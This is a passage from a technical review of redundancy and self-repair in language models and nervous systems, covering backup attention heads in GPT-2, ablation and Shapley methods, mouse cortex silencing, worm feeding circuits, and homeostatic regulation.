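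None of the three edges was essential, since removing any one of them from the full model left accuracy at 99.8% or higher. Searches that excluded all three found no good circuit for the whole task, but they succeeded when Chen and colleagues treated sentences with the two names in different orders as separate tasks. A single task may therefore combine cases that the model handles in different ways. As further evidence, *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026) reports that a circuit found for one version of a task often failed on another.

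Chen and colleagues also show that arbitrary details of a search can change the circuit it finds, even when the model and task stay the same. ACDC tests the heads within a layer in numerical order, although the numbers have no meaning. When the researchers changed only this order, the circuits averaged 353 edges but had just 174 in common.

### All subsets of twelve neurons

If a group of components is small enough, researchers can test every subset instead of searching. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, picked 12 MLP neurons that seemed important for a question and measured the effect of all 2¹² = 4,096 subsets.

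The questions took two steps. To work out who killed the father of the main character of *The Lion King*, for example, a model has to identify Simba and then answer "Scar". Yavuz ran the model on the first step alone, asking only who the main character is, and copied the neurons' activations from that run into a run on the full question. This often made the model prefer "Simba". Copying the activations of 12 random neurons never changed the answer.

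| Model | Questions tested | Answer changed by all 12 neurons | Of these, changed by either of two disjoint subsets | Size of smallest subset that changed the answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 11 | 10 | 3 | 1–6 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 11 | 10 | 7 | 1–8 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 10 | 8 | 7 | 1–7 |

So in many cases, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change the answer. Yavuz judged this by comparing the scores of the two answers and did not confirm it by having the model generate a reply for each subset.

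Disjoint subsets need not be separate mechanisms. The neurons' effects were close to additive, and additive effects alone can produce such subsets. Suppose each of the 12 neurons reduces the correct answer's lead by 1 logit. If the lead is 3, any four neurons will reverse it, and the 12 can form three separate groups of four. If the lead is 7, reversing it takes eight neurons, and any two groups of eight must overlap, even though each neuron does the same thing as before.

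Disjoint subsets could change the answer in 13 of the 15 cases where the correct answer led by less than 4 logits, but in only 4 of the 13 where it led by more. Yavuz chose the cut-off of 4 after seeing some of the data, so the contrast may be exaggerated. The results still suggest that whether a group appears unique depends partly on how confident the model was to begin with.

An earlier experiment in the same study shows how much a result can depend on the type of ablation. Yavuz selected 12 neurons that affected how Qwen3-0.6B answered multiple-choice questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero reduced the correct answer's lead by 27%, while zeroing random neurons had almost no effect. The effect was similar on reworded questions and new ones. By the usual standards, the 12 neurons would seem to be part of a circuit for capital cities.

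But replacing these neurons' activations with those from other questions about capitals barely changed the lead. The activations were nearly the same on every question, so zero ablation had evidently removed a constant signal rather than information about any particular city. In eight of the ten questions, disjoint subsets of these neurons each produced at least half of the group's effect, so even a group that carries no specific information can appear to contain alternative circuits.

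### How much error to allow

The number of sufficient circuits also depends on how well a circuit has to perform. Mahdavi, Zamanifar and colleagues (2026) studied this in *ApproxBrain*, using an untrained model of how flies walk. Its 4,604 neurons follow the mapped wiring of a fly's nerve cord, and stimulating one of them should make the motor neurons produce a rhythm. An earlier study had reduced the circuit to 148 neurons: the stimulated neuron, 144 motor neurons and three interneurons between them.

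Mahdavi and colleagues measured how much the rhythm weakened when they silenced all the other neurons. They averaged the weakening over 32 randomly drawn parameter sets, on a scale where a complete loss of the rhythm would be close to 1.

| Interneurons kept | Average loss | Sufficient if a loss of 0.05 is allowed | Sufficient if a loss of 0.10 is allowed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 277, 617 and 1167 (the published circuit) | 0.017 | Yes | Yes |
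| 277, 617 and 86 | 0.078 | No | Yes |
| Another set of four | 0.090 | No | Yes |
| Any two of the published three | 0.912 | No | No |

With a permitted loss of 0.05, the researchers found no other sufficient circuit the same size as the published one. With 0.10, there were at least three sufficient circuits, each with 148 or 149 neurons. They did not test every possible combination, so there could be more at either level.

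The same experiment illustrates the difference between redundancy and degeneracy. Replacing neuron 1167 with its counterpart of the same type on the other side of the body stopped the rhythm, while replacing it with neuron 86, which belongs to a different type, preserved most of the rhythm.

Stricter requirements can also reduce variety among circuits in language models. Chen and colleagues used another search method to find circuits for IOI in GPT-2. When the circuits only had to choose the right name, the least similar pair had an overlap of 0.064. When they also had to match the full model's probabilities for every other token, the lowest overlap was 0.340. In the pyloric search, by contrast, stricter tests eliminated most of the circuits, but most synapses could still have almost any strength.

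How researchers average the errors also matters. The published walking circuit easily met the limit of 0.05 on average, but its loss was 0.332 with one of the 32 sets of parameters. If Mahdavi and colleagues had required every set to stay within the limit, this circuit would have failed. Adding neuron 86 reduced the worst loss to 0.004, so a neuron that seemed unnecessary by the average would have been needed under the stricter rule.

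## Removing several parts together

Ablating one part at a time tests each part while all the others still work. If another part can do the same job, the ablation shows no effect, no matter how much the system depends on the pair. Removing both at once reveals the dependence, but researchers first have to find the right pair.

### Two parts that can replace each other

Suppose a system scores 10 on a task as long as it has part A or part B. Removing either part alone doesn't change the score, but removing both lowers it by 10. The interaction between two parts is the drop in score from removing both minus the drops from removing each alone, which here is 10 − 0 − 0 = 10.

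The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing credit, instead averages the loss from removing each part over every order in which the parts could be removed. If A is removed first, its removal causes a loss of 0 and B's then causes a loss of 10. These losses are swapped if B is removed first. Each part therefore gets a credit of 5, and the credits add up to the joint loss.

| How A and B work | Loss without A | Loss without B | Loss without both | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
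|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either one suffices | 0 | 0 | 10 | 10 | 5 |
| Each supplies half | 5 | 5 | 10 | 0 | 5 |
| Both are necessary | 10 | 10 | 10 | −10 | 5 |

The Shapley values are the same in all three cases, so they do not distinguish a backup from a partner. The interaction does, but it does not show which parts were active before any were removed. The numbers in the first row would be the same whether A and B are always active or A does everything and B starts only when A fails.

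Testing every pair can also miss a dependence. If any one of three parts is enough, removing two of them has no effect, and the dependence shows only when all three are removed. The 144 heads of GPT-2-small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. The three name movers and eight backups are one of about nine quadrillion possible sets of eleven heads.

### Gradient methods that allow for self-repair

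Even single ablations are slow in large models, so researchers often estimate their effects from gradients. Attribution patching (AtP) multiplies a component's activation by the output's sensitivity to it, which scores every component after one forward and one backward pass. Erasure distorts this estimate. If a head adds 1.0 to a logit and a later layer subtracts 0.9 in response, the two paths nearly cancel and the head scores only 0.1.

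AtP*, an improved version of AtP that János Kramár and colleagues published in 2024, includes a correction for this problem called GradDrop. As Gong and colleagues describe it, GradDrop repeats the backward pass once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through what that layer adds to the residual stream, and then averages the absolute scores. If the head above is in a 12-layer model, it scores 1.0 when the erasing layer is blocked, 0 when its own layer is blocked, and 0.1 when any of the other ten is blocked. GradDrop divides the total of 2.0 by 11 instead of 12, because blocking a head's own layer always gives 0. The head's score rises from 0.1 to 0.18.

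GIM, which Joakim Edin and colleagues introduced in 2025, also changes the backward pass to account for interactions. One interaction it targets is self-repair inside an attention head. The head's attention weights add up to one, so when the weight on one token falls, the weights on others rise. If the other tokens carry the same information as the first, the head's output hardly changes, and a standard gradient understates how much the first token mattered.

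These corrections help when the rest of the model hides a part's influence, but they don't address a backup that has no influence yet. GradDrop blocks paths in the backward pass but leaves the forward pass intact, so the primary heads are still working when it measures the backup.

### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues avoid searching through combinations by starting from a set of heads that the researcher already knows, such as the three name movers. Their method, conditional co-ablation, first ablates every other head alone in the intact model and measures the effect. It then removes the known set and ablates every other head again, measuring the effect from this new starting point. A head's score is the growth in its effect:

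score(*u*) = *E*(*u*, known set removed) − *E*(*u*, known set present)

A head that has no effect in either state scores zero. So does a head that matters equally in both, because the subtraction removes the importance it already had.

Gong and colleagues calculate *E* as the variance of the changes in the tokens' logits, weighting each token by its probability in the intact model. If every logit rises by 1, the variance is correctly zero, because the probabilities have not changed. *E* can be calculated without knowing the correct answer, but it does not distinguish heads that help the task from heads that harm it, so a high score alone does not show that a head is a backup.

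With 141 candidates, the method needs 283 runs through the prompts, plus the intact run. Gong and colleagues timed the whole procedure with 48 prompts on one graphics processor. It took about six seconds for GPT-2-small and six minutes for Llama-3.1-8B, which has 1,024 heads.

The case for removing the known set first rests partly on a small constructed model. Let *q* be 1 when the primary path works and 0 when it is missing, let *a* be the activation of a backup, and let *w* be a change in the logits that favours the right answer. The output is

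*z* = base + [*q* + (1 − *q*)*a*] × *w*

A second, irrelevant candidate also has activation 1 but does not appear in the formula. While *q* is 1, the bracket equals 1 whatever *a* is, so ablating the backup has no effect and the output has no sensitivity to it. The same is true of the irrelevant candidate. Any score based only on a component's activation, sensitivity and single-ablation effect must therefore be the same for both. Once *q* is 0, the bracket equals *a*, and the whole output depends on the backup.

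This proof covers only the effects of one head at a time, so an intact model can still contain other clues to which heads are backups. In indirect object identification (IOI), the real backup heads already attend to the correct name about six times as strongly as other heads do. Ranking heads by that attention alone puts a random backup above a random other head 96% of the time. Ranking them by how strongly their activity correlates with that of the name movers does so 93% of the time. The first ranking requires knowing what a name mover does, and the second requires knowing which heads are name movers.

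A second proof shows what the conditional test measures. If the known set consists of heads *s* and *t*, the change in head *u*'s effect on the logits is

*I*(*u*, *s*) + *I*(*u*, *t*) + *I*(*u*, *s*, *t*)

where each *I* is an interaction, the part of a joint effect that smaller combinations do not explain. When any one of three parts suffices, the two pair terms are 0 and the last is 10. The conditional test captures the total without measuring each term, however many heads are in the known set. The price is that it cannot separate the terms, and positive and negative ones may cancel.

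### Finding the name movers' backups

On IOI, conditional co-ablation had an AUC of 0.941, meaning that it ranked a random documented backup above a random other head 94.1% of the time. GradDrop, the best of the intact-model attribution methods that Gong and colleagues tried, reached 0.665. Measuring effects only after removing the name movers reached only 0.758, because heads that matter with or without the name movers also score highly.

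Most of the improvement comes from comparing heads before and after the removal, rather than from the particular measure. When Gong and colleagues ran GradDrop before and after removing the name movers and ranked heads by the difference, its AUC rose to 0.938. Ranking heads by the change in their direct effect on the two names, which is how the backups were originally found, reached 0.971. This is unsurprising, since the labels came from a similar procedure. Dividing a head's effect after the removal by its effect before, instead of subtracting, gave 0.984, but the gain over the standard score was not statistically significant.

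All eight backups are in the last three layers, but the AUC was still 0.909 among the heads of those layers, so depth alone does not explain the result. Normalization does not explain it either. Freezing its scaling factors raised the AUC to 0.983, mainly by reducing the apparent growth of other heads.

Only 8 of the 141 candidate heads are documented backups, so a ranking with a high AUC can still place many other heads near the top. The first eight heads included four documented backups, and the first twenty included about six. Some of the others may be real backups that the original study missed. Gong and colleagues separately listed five weak, name-moving heads using only measurements of the intact model. Three were documented backups, and the other two, 11.1 and 11.6, were new. Together, the five contributed more after the name movers were removed.

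The method depends on removing the right heads first. Gong and colleagues searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for the 16 that best matched the name movers in depth, damage to the task and overall effect on the output. Removing these instead gave an average AUC of 0.40, slightly worse than chance. The backups therefore grow in response to losing the name movers, not to damage in general. Knowing only one name mover still gave an AUC of 0.94, but adding four unrelated heads to the correct three reduced it to 0.74.

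### What the joint loss adds

Gong and colleagues also removed the name movers and their documented backups together:

| Heads removed | Sum of the single losses | Joint loss |
|---|---|---|
| 3 name movers | 0.30 | 0.28 |
| 8 backups | 0.37 | 0.30 |
| All 11 | 0.67 | 1.30 |

Removing the eleven heads together causes a loss 1.9 times the sum of the losses from removing each one alone. For random sets of eleven heads, the joint loss was roughly equal to the sum of the single losses, so removing eleven heads does not by itself produce such an excess. About half of the original margin of 2.57 remains, so other parts of the model also support the answer.

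If we treat each group as one part, the interaction between them is 1.30 − 0.28 − 0.30 = 0.72. The Shapley values would be 0.64 for the name movers and 0.66 for the backups. In the intact model, however, the name movers' direct contribution is 2.52, more than four times the backups' 0.57. The similar Shapley values are therefore a reasonable description of what the model could lose, but they poorly reflect how much it normally uses each group.

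A circuit diagram that omits the backups also predicts the wrong response to damage. Gong and colleagues measured this error by mean-ablating everything outside a circuit, removing the name movers, and comparing the fall in the circuit's margin with the fall in the full model's. The difference, which they call incompleteness, was 0.47 without the backups, 0.24 with the eight heads that conditional co-ablation ranked highest added, and 0.50 with eight random heads added instead.

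A smaller error does not prove that the added heads are the right ones. Adding the heads with the largest effects after removal reduced the error further, to 0.18, though only one of them was a documented backup. A stricter check compares the margin after ablating the name movers and the selected heads with the margin after ablating the name movers and the documented backups. For heads selected by conditional co-ablation, the two margins differed by 0.99 on average. That difference is large compared with the intact margin of 2.57, though Gong and colleagues describe it as a close match. Random heads gave a difference of 1.24. The probabilities of all possible next tokens matched more clearly.

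### Other behaviours and eight other models

Documented backups exist only for IOI in GPT-2-small, so Gong and colleagues needed another standard elsewhere in the model. They removed a set of heads, froze one later head at its normal output, and counted any further loss as repair by that head. They compared this measure with the conditional score in 12 cases (four kinds of head, each with three forms of prompt). The rank correlation was positive in 11 cases but averaged only 0.12. The score carries some information about repair outside the name movers, but too little to identify individual backups with confidence.

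The tests on eight other models, with 160 million to 8 billion parameters, used repeated sequences of random tokens. The researchers removed the four heads most responsible for continuing the repetition, then ten more chosen by conditional co-ablation. In every model, this did more damage than removing the same four heads and ten random ones, from 1.9 times as much in Pythia-160M to 22 times as much in Qwen2.5-7B.

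Outperforming random selection is an easy test, and GradDrop had no consistent advantage over simpler methods. In three of the eight models, removing the heads chosen by single ablation did more damage than removing GradDrop's. Averaged over the model families, GradDrop's choices did slightly more, with 6.9 times the damage of removing random heads, compared with 6.7 times for single ablation. The measure counts all damage, so a head that always mattered scores as well as one that became important only after the others were removed. The experiments therefore show that the selected heads support the behaviour, but provide only weak evidence that some are dormant backups.

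### Dormant backups or standing counterweights

Gong and colleagues describe backups as dormant until the primary heads fail. Ahmad and colleagues, who measured responses to graded changes in a signal, argue that compensating parts already act in the intact model and that an ablation only releases them. The two accounts partly describe different things, since a part can contribute nothing now and still be ready to respond to the smallest change.

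For example, ablating Gong's constructed backup changes the output by (1 − *q*)*w*, which is zero in the intact model and grows linearly as *q* falls. This is the gap-filling pattern, so the backup is completely dormant in the intact model and also follows the law that Ahmad and colleagues found.

The real backups respond gradually too. Gong and colleagues reduced the name movers' output in quarter steps and measured the average cost of then ablating one backup:

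| Share of the name movers' output removed | Average loss from ablating one backup |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.047 |
| 25% | 0.062 |
| 50% | 0.076 |
| 75% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 0.104 |

The steps are almost equal, and the first value is already above zero. On average, then, these heads are not fully dormant, and they respond before failure is complete. The experiment also fills a gap in the evidence from Ahmad and colleagues, who swapped the names that the heads carried but never reduced the heads' output to zero. However, the average could rise smoothly even if eight heads each switched on abruptly at a different point, or if one head did so at different points on different prompts.

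Both accounts also allow for joint interventions. In three of the four larger models that Ahmad and colleagues studied, two neurons carried much of the signal about whether a statement was true. Changing both neurons affected more of the later components than changing either one alone. For small changes, the response to changing both exceeded the sum of the responses to changing each one, probably because the other neuron still supplied part of the signal when only one was changed.

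The conflict is over what happens to the later component. If the release that Ahmad and colleagues describe means that an opposition disappears, it does not fit the eight documented backups as a group, because their combined direct contribution was already positive before the ablation. It fits the other 133 heads better. Their combined contribution rose from −0.77 before the ablation to +0.39 after it, and this rise of 1.16 was slightly larger than that of the backups. The group includes the copy-suppressing head 10.7, but the total does not show how much of the change came from suppression ending and how much from other heads beginning to help.

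Head 10.6 could help decide between the accounts. Its direct contribution rose from 0.07 to 0.21 when Gong and colleagues removed the name movers, but it barely responded when Ahmad and colleagues exchanged the names carried by two of them, 9.6 and 9.9. The third name mover, 10.0, cannot explain the difference by changing 10.6's input, because both heads are in the same layer. Head 10.6 may respond when no name has been moved, whereas an exchange still moves a name. The difference may also arise because Gong's figure is a direct contribution and Ahmad's is a total effect.

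A decisive experiment would apply both interventions to the same heads and prompts, with the normalization frozen and the same measure used for both. It would weaken the name movers in small steps and plot each backup's response for each prompt. If the response changes at the first small step, the coupling is present in the intact model. If the curve is flat until some threshold, the backup is dormant in the stronger sense. A head that starts near zero and rises steadily would support part of each account, because it is already coupled to the name movers but contributes only when they are weakened. If head 10.6 responds to removal but not to exchange, it must depend on something other than which name the name movers promote.

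### Silencing one or both sides of the premotor cortex

Experiments on mice have used joint removal to find out how two parts of the brain support each other. Janelia Research Campus' *Learning How the Brain Recovers from Disruptions* (2016) describes work by Nuo Li, Karel Svoboda, Shaul Druckmann and colleagues on a premotor area with a counterpart in each hemisphere. Neurons in this area hold the plan for a movement while a mouse that has been instructed to make it waits to act.

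The researchers briefly silenced the area with a laser. When they silenced one side, its activity later returned to where it would have been without the interruption, and the mice usually made the correct movement. When they silenced both sides, recovery was impaired and the mice performed poorly. This resembles the pair in which either part suffices, except that the silenced side came back into operation and regained the lost information, which an ablated head cannot do.

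That information could have come from the other hemisphere or from elsewhere. To find out which, the researchers disconnected the two sides and again silenced one. The intact side could still hold the plan, but the silenced side did not recover. Existing models of such memory did not reproduce the recovery until the team gave them two connected modules that could each maintain the activity alone.

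Hu and colleagues recommend comparing interventions in this way when studying neural networks, because the comparison can separate explanations that a single intervention cannot. If each hemisphere relied only on itself, a silenced side would not regain the plan, and if each needed the other throughout, silencing one would disrupt both. Recovery after one-sided but not two-sided silencing suggests that the hemispheres are modules that can work separately and restore each other.

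The arrangement varies between mice. In *Modularity and robustness of frontal cortical networks*, Chen, Kang and colleagues (2021) recorded from both hemispheres of 39 mice while silencing one. The animals felt a pole with their whiskers, waited 1.7 seconds, and licked left or right depending on where it had been. In many mice, either side kept its information about the coming choice while the other was silent. In others, silencing the left side eliminated the information on the right, but silencing the right had little effect on the left.

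On average, silencing one side only reduced correct choices from 83.9% to 77.3%, but recovery depended strongly on whether the other side had kept its information during the silencing. In ordinary trials, the researchers could predict the choice from the activity of either hemisphere, so both carried the information. Two copies were not enough to protect it unless they were independent enough that damage to one would not spread to the other.

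The two regions are mirror images, so they are closer to being strictly redundant than most pairs in this field, but they are not always interchangeable. The side that received the touch signal was dominant. When Chen, Kang and colleagues trained other mice with the pole on the left, the right hemisphere tended to dominate instead.

Silencing a second area can also show what has taken over after a slower recovery. In *Interhemispherically dynamic representation of an eye movement-related activity in mouse frontal cortex*, suppressing a frontal area on one side at first increased the average time to make an eye movement towards the opposite side from 0.89 to 1.69 seconds. After about four days of repeated suppression, the delay had mostly gone (0.83 seconds with suppression, 0.59 without). Suppressing both sides then brought it back (1.27 seconds with suppression, 0.45 without). This suggests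 that the second hemisphere had taken over, provided that suppressing it alone would not have delayed the same movements.

A larger effect from removing two parts together does not always show how the parts are arranged. *The role of forelimb motor cortex areas in goal directed action* reports that silencing two forelimb areas together impaired mice more than silencing either one, even with weaker laser light. The areas might do the same job at all times, or other areas might compensate quickly when only one is lost. The comparison alone cannot distinguish these explanations, just as the first row of the two-part table can describe either a dormant backup or two active parts.

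### Parallel pathways in the worm's pharynx

The pharynx, the feeding organ of the roundworm *Caenorhabditis elegans*, is a muscular pump with only 20 neurons of its own, of 14 types. Trojanowski et al. (2014), in *Neural and genetic degeneracy underlies Caenorhabditis elegans feeding behavior*, used light to excite or inhibit particular cells and found that four types of neuron (MC, M2, M4 and I1) form several direct and indirect pathways that excite pumping. They describe the network as degenerate rather than redundant because these neurons differ in structure.

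Removing two neurons together helps to distinguish direct pathways to a muscle from indirect ones. If one neuron excites the muscle only through a second neuron, removing both reduces the muscle's response no more than removing the second alone. If they reach the muscle by separate routes and can replace each other, removing both reduces the response by more than the sum of the two separate reductions. The difference between the joint effect and that sum is called the interaction. In a network with both kinds of pathway, it may be near zero because the effects of backups and dependencies have cancelled.

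Removing all the pharyngeal neurons does not settle how the pump works either. Killing them with a laser does not completely stop pumping, which suggests that the muscle can produce a rhythm by itself. Yet mutations that prevent neurons from signalling with acetylcholine do stop it. If the pharyngeal neurons influenced the muscle only through acetylcholine, the mutations should do no more harm than killing the cells. Either some acetylcholine remains after the neurons die, or the mutations have effects beyond these neurons.

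The duration of a manipulation can also affect its result. Brief manipulations had identified neurons that the worm needs to change its response to temperature after starvation. *Chronic vs acute manipulations reveal degeneracy in a thermosensory neuron network* (Yeon, Takeishi and Sengupta, 2021) reports that when these neurons were silenced long-term, other mechanisms compensated and the behaviour remained. A biologist who permanently removes a second neuron to expose a backup may therefore give the animal time to develop a third mechanism.

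### Shapley analysis with many lesions

With more than two parts, a researcher can remove them in many combinations and average each part's effect across those combinations. Alon Keinan, Eytan Ruppin and colleagues introduced this method to neuroscience in 2004 as multi-perturbation Shapley analysis. Neuron Shapley, from 2020, applies the same principle to artificial networks. Both methods can detect a part's contribution even when removing that part alone has no visible effect, because some combinations also remove the parts that normally compensate for its loss.

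Suppose a primary part has two backups, and any one of the three can do the whole job, which is worth 10. Removing a part has an effect only if the other two are already gone. This happens in a third of the possible removal orders, so each part's share is 10/3 (about 3.3). Adding another equally good backup reduces every share to 2.5, even though the primary does the same work in the intact system as before.

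The exact calculation requires testing every combination of removed parts. The eleven name movers and backups have 2,048 combinations, which is manageable in GPT-2-small, but all 144 heads have about 2 × 10⁴³. Researchers can instead sample random orders of removal and average the resulting losses in performance. However, many of the sampled combinations still remove half the model or more. The remaining parts then receive inputs unlike any they met in training, so their failures may be poor evidence of how the model normally works. Conditional co-ablation measures effects in a single damaged state that the researcher chooses, so its results are narrower but easier to interpret.

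### The limits in models and animals

In a language model, testing one more combination takes a fraction of a second, and every test starts from the same intact system. The main difficulties are the number of combinations and the choice of replacement values. Knowing part of the circuit leaves fewer combinations to test, but the result then depends on that knowledge being right, as the matched wrong sets show.

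Experimenters can test fewer combinations in animals than in transformers. The worm's 14 types of pharyngeal neuron give 16,384 combinations, and permanent lesions would require separate worms for each. Experimenters can use light to silence the same neurons repeatedly, but they can reach only a few sites, and the silencing may be incomplete or disturb other areas. After every lesion, the animal also has some time to change before the next test.

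Using different animals for different lesions creates a further error that doesn't arise with copies of one model. If half the animals rely entirely on A and half entirely on B, removing either part might lower the average score by 5, and removing both would lower it by 10. The interaction is zero, as it would be if each part supplied half the performance in every animal, although no animal works that way. Chen, Kang and colleagues could find the differences among their mice because they silenced each hemisphere separately in the same animals and recorded from both.

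## How compensation arises through training, development and regulation

A language model in ordinary use never loses a head or a layer, so the ability to compensate for such a loss seems to waste parameters, a puzzle McGrath and colleagues raised about their own results. Neurons, by contrast, constantly replace their channel proteins, and neurons in the crab's rhythm-generating circuits grow several-fold between youth and adulthood. A mechanism that corrects for such changes is useful even if no experimenter removes anything.

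### Dropout and damage during training

Self-repair can arise without dropout, since the Hydra effect appeared in a model trained with neither dropout nor stochastic depth, a related technique that skips random layers. Wang and colleagues had suspected dropout as the cause in GPT-2-small, which would make sense because dropout favors networks that can work with parts missing. McGrath and colleagues say the Hydra effect disproves this hypothesis, but dropout might still strengthen self-repair in models that use it. A direct test would compare two models that differ only in whether their training included dropout.

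The opposition between neighbouring layers does not support the dropout hypothesis. Patrawala and colleagues point out that GPT-2 and Phi-3 lack this opposition, although both include dropout in their designs. If dropout affects this kind of cancellation at all, it may make it less likely.

McGrath and colleagues suggest that training might cause similar damage by accident. Gradient descent, the procedure that adjusts the weights, might occasionally break a component while improving the model in other ways. A network whose later layers could compensate for the broken component would then do better during training, even if that ability had no use afterwards. They call this "natural dropout" and stress that it is conjecture. If it is right, components should sometimes fail between saved versions of a model, and models with less stable training should recover better from ablation. McGrath and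 colleagues tested neither prediction. They mention another possible cause, superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions, but do not explain how it would produce repair.

### Iterative inference

Under the iterative inference hypothesis, each layer refines the model's current prediction. If this is correct, later heads contribute to ordinary predictions rather than serving only as backups for earlier heads. Training would favour them because they improve those predictions, and recovery from ablation would be a side effect.

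Some heads contribute less when their own output is added to their input, as if the task were already done. Rushing and Nanda call these heads self-repressing and count them as evidence for the hypothesis. But they also found self-reinforcing heads, which contributed more in the same test, and heads that showed both patterns. Self-reinforcing heads don't fit the idea of reducing an error, so the test supports the hypothesis only for some heads.

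Head 10.6, one of the backup heads in GPT-2-small, also fits iterative inference. Gong and colleagues report that in the intact model it puts 0.29 of its attention on the correct name but contributes almost nothing to the margin. Under iterative inference, it would write little because the name movers have already supplied the name. But a head that training had shaped specifically as a backup could behave the same way.

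The main evidence against the iterative inference hypothesis is that previous-token heads and induction heads do not seem to be self-repaired. Rushing and Nanda suggest that these heads' tasks may be so basic that the model has dedicated heads for them. A later layer also cannot easily take over an early step of a longer circuit, because the components that needed that step's result have already run. Iterative inference is therefore more plausible for writing the answer, which many late layers can do, than for the steps before it.

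### Repair as a by-product

Rushing and Nanda first assumed that self-repair served a purpose, but became more cautious when they found that the final normalization contributed to it. Training does not prepare a model for the unnatural internal states that ablation can cause, so some apparent repair may be an accident of how the model responds to them.

If unnatural states caused all the repair, it should disappear when researchers keep activations within their natural range. The dose experiments by Ahmad and colleagues are evidence against this explanation, because later components responded even to activations within that range.

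Repair could also be a by-product of something useful that the intact model does. The best example is copy suppression, which improves ordinary predictions and leads to anti-erasure after an ablation. Iterative inference is another explanation of this kind. Under the dropout and natural-dropout hypotheses, however, training rewards the recovery itself.

### Mechanisms that appear during training

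Patrawala and colleagues traced when opposition between neighbouring layers develops, using seven checkpoints (versions saved during training) from each of three OLMo models. In OLMo 7B, neighbouring layers did not consistently oppose each other 5% of the way through training. By 21%, or about half a trillion tokens, opposition had appeared in the middle of the network, and it then grew stronger and spread to more layers. The other two models developed it in the same way.

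A transformer's design therefore does not produce this opposition by itself. The opposition also strengthened despite weight decay, a standard part of training that steadily shrinks weights unless they help the model. This suggests that the weights behind the opposition are useful, although the opposition itself could be a side effect of what they do.

Copy suppression may appear more abruptly. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) examines a stage of training when models do worse than chance on a task before recovering. It takes a suppressing head from a finished model with 160 million parameters and traces it back through earlier checkpoints.

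| Training step | Attention to a word's second mention | Output (negative values mean suppression) |
|---|---|---|
| 512 | 0.047 | −0.005 |
| 1,000 | 0.021 | −0.016 |
| 2,000 (worst performance) | 0.009 | −0.034 |
| 3,000 | 0.849 | −1.338 |
| 5,000 | 0.692 | −4.590 |
| End of training | 0.934 | −6.220 |

The head was nearly inactive when the model performed worst and strongly active by the next checkpoint in the table, while performance was recovering. A model with 410 million parameters showed a similar change. Because the researchers selected the head at the end of training, other heads could have done some of the suppression earlier in training.

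The timing fits the idea that suppression develops because it helps with ordinary predictions. But these studies tracked mechanisms that can contribute to self-repair and did not track self-repair itself. To find out when self-repair begins, researchers would have to ablate the same heads at each checkpoint and measure the recovery.

### Further training on one task

In *Neuroplasticity and Corruption in Model Mechanisms*, Chhabra, Zhu and Khalili (2025) measured self-repair over time in a model that had already finished its main training. They trained GPT-2-small further on 6,360 sentences for indirect object identification. The correct name's lead over the other name rose from about 3.5 logits to 11.56 after three passes through the sentences and 26.83 after 100.

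Self-repair of name mover 9.9 grew roughly linearly until its behaviour abruptly shifted. Chhabra and colleagues suspect that dropout and a growing number of backup heads caused the increase, but they did not test either explanation.

The increase in self-repair may also be a poor indicator of how completely the model recovers, because it was measured in logits and most of the circuit became stronger during the same training. If a head's direct effect grew from 2 to 6 logits and self-repair grew from 1.4 to 4.2, self-repair would have tripled, but the model would still restore 70% of the lost effect.

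One backup head, 10.10, began to act as a regular name mover, and its contribution in the intact model rose from 0.4 to 1.8 after three passes. A little training can give a backup head a regular role, so backups are evidently not a permanent type of head.

The heads that lower the correct name's logit also became stronger, although they work against the task. Chhabra and colleagues take this as a hint that these heads matter to the task in some other way. A simpler explanation is that these copy-suppressing heads had more to suppress because the name movers were stronger, even if their own weights hardly changed.

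### Training a damaged model

Researchers must damage a model and then train it again to see anything like a lobster ganglion's slow recovery from a nerve cut. Chhabra and colleagues did the damage by training GPT-2-small on sentences with wrong answers, such as "Mark gave flowers to Mark". After five passes, the correct name's margin over the repeated one had fallen from 3.55 to −11.06, so the model strongly preferred the wrong name. The name movers now promoted the repeated name, and the heads that had opposed the correct name now opposed the repeated one.

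The researchers then trained the damaged model on correct sentences. Its performance recovered, and the original heads resumed their old roles, with stronger effects than before. The circuit they found in the retrained model reproduced 96% of the model's performance. A model they had trained on sentences ending in random names also recovered, and its circuit reproduced 95% of that model's performance.

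The lobster's neurons, by contrast, recovered with different conductances. But the two kinds of damage are hard to compare. The false sentences changed what the heads did without removing any of them, and a short period of training probably left most weights close to their original values, so returning to the old circuit may have been the easiest way to improve. Permanently deleting the name movers and retraining the rest of the model would match the nerve cut more closely and would show whether the backup heads take over for good.

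A damaged model can also regain its abilities without returning to its old weights. In *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), a model with 27 billion parameters repaired a damaged copy of itself by editing the copy's weights, with no further training. It found a damaged weight matrix and clipped it, limiting the size of its values. With this edit alone, the copy solved 110 problems, all of which it had failed when damaged. The original model solved 117, including 95 of the same problems.

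The model also clipped 19 other matrices. Across all 20, it changed 158,399 weights (0.013%), giving them new values instead of restoring the originals. Of the four model sizes in the study, only this one succeeded. The result shows that more than one set of weights can support much the same performance. However, a model made this repair by inspecting the copy and choosing the edits, whereas a neuron must recover through its own processes.

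### Regulation towards a target

O'Leary (2018) explains in *Homeostasis, failure of homeostasis and degenerate ion channel regulation* that neurons can compensate at two speeds. In the faster case, if a drug blocks one potassium channel, other channels already in the membrane may immediately take over part of its function. *Biological complexity facilitates tuning of the neuronal parameter space* reports that detailed models of one type of brain cell tolerated changes to their channels better than simplified versions with fewer channel types.

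In slow compensation, or homeostatic regulation, a cell senses its average activity, usually through the amount of calcium that enters it, and makes more or fewer ion channels until its activity returns to a target level.

Stolting and Beer use a simple version of this rule. Each neuron has a bias, a number that sets how easily it becomes active, and an output between 0 and 1. The bias changes at the rate

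d(bias)/dt = error/τ

where τ is a time constant that sets the speed of regulation. The error is zero while the average output stays within a target range. Below the range, it is the lower limit minus the output, and above the range, it is the upper limit minus the output.

Suppose the target range is 0.30 to 0.35, τ is 100 seconds, and a disturbance has reduced a neuron's average output to 0.20. The error is 0.30 − 0.20 = 0.10, so the bias rises by 0.001 per second. After ten seconds, a bias of 2.00 has risen to 2.01, and the neuron is slightly more excitable. If the average output were 0.50, the error would be 0.35 − 0.50 = −0.15, and the bias would fall from 2.00 to 1.985 in the same time. The rule repeats this correction until the output is back in the range. It does not store the original bias, so the bias can settle at a different value.

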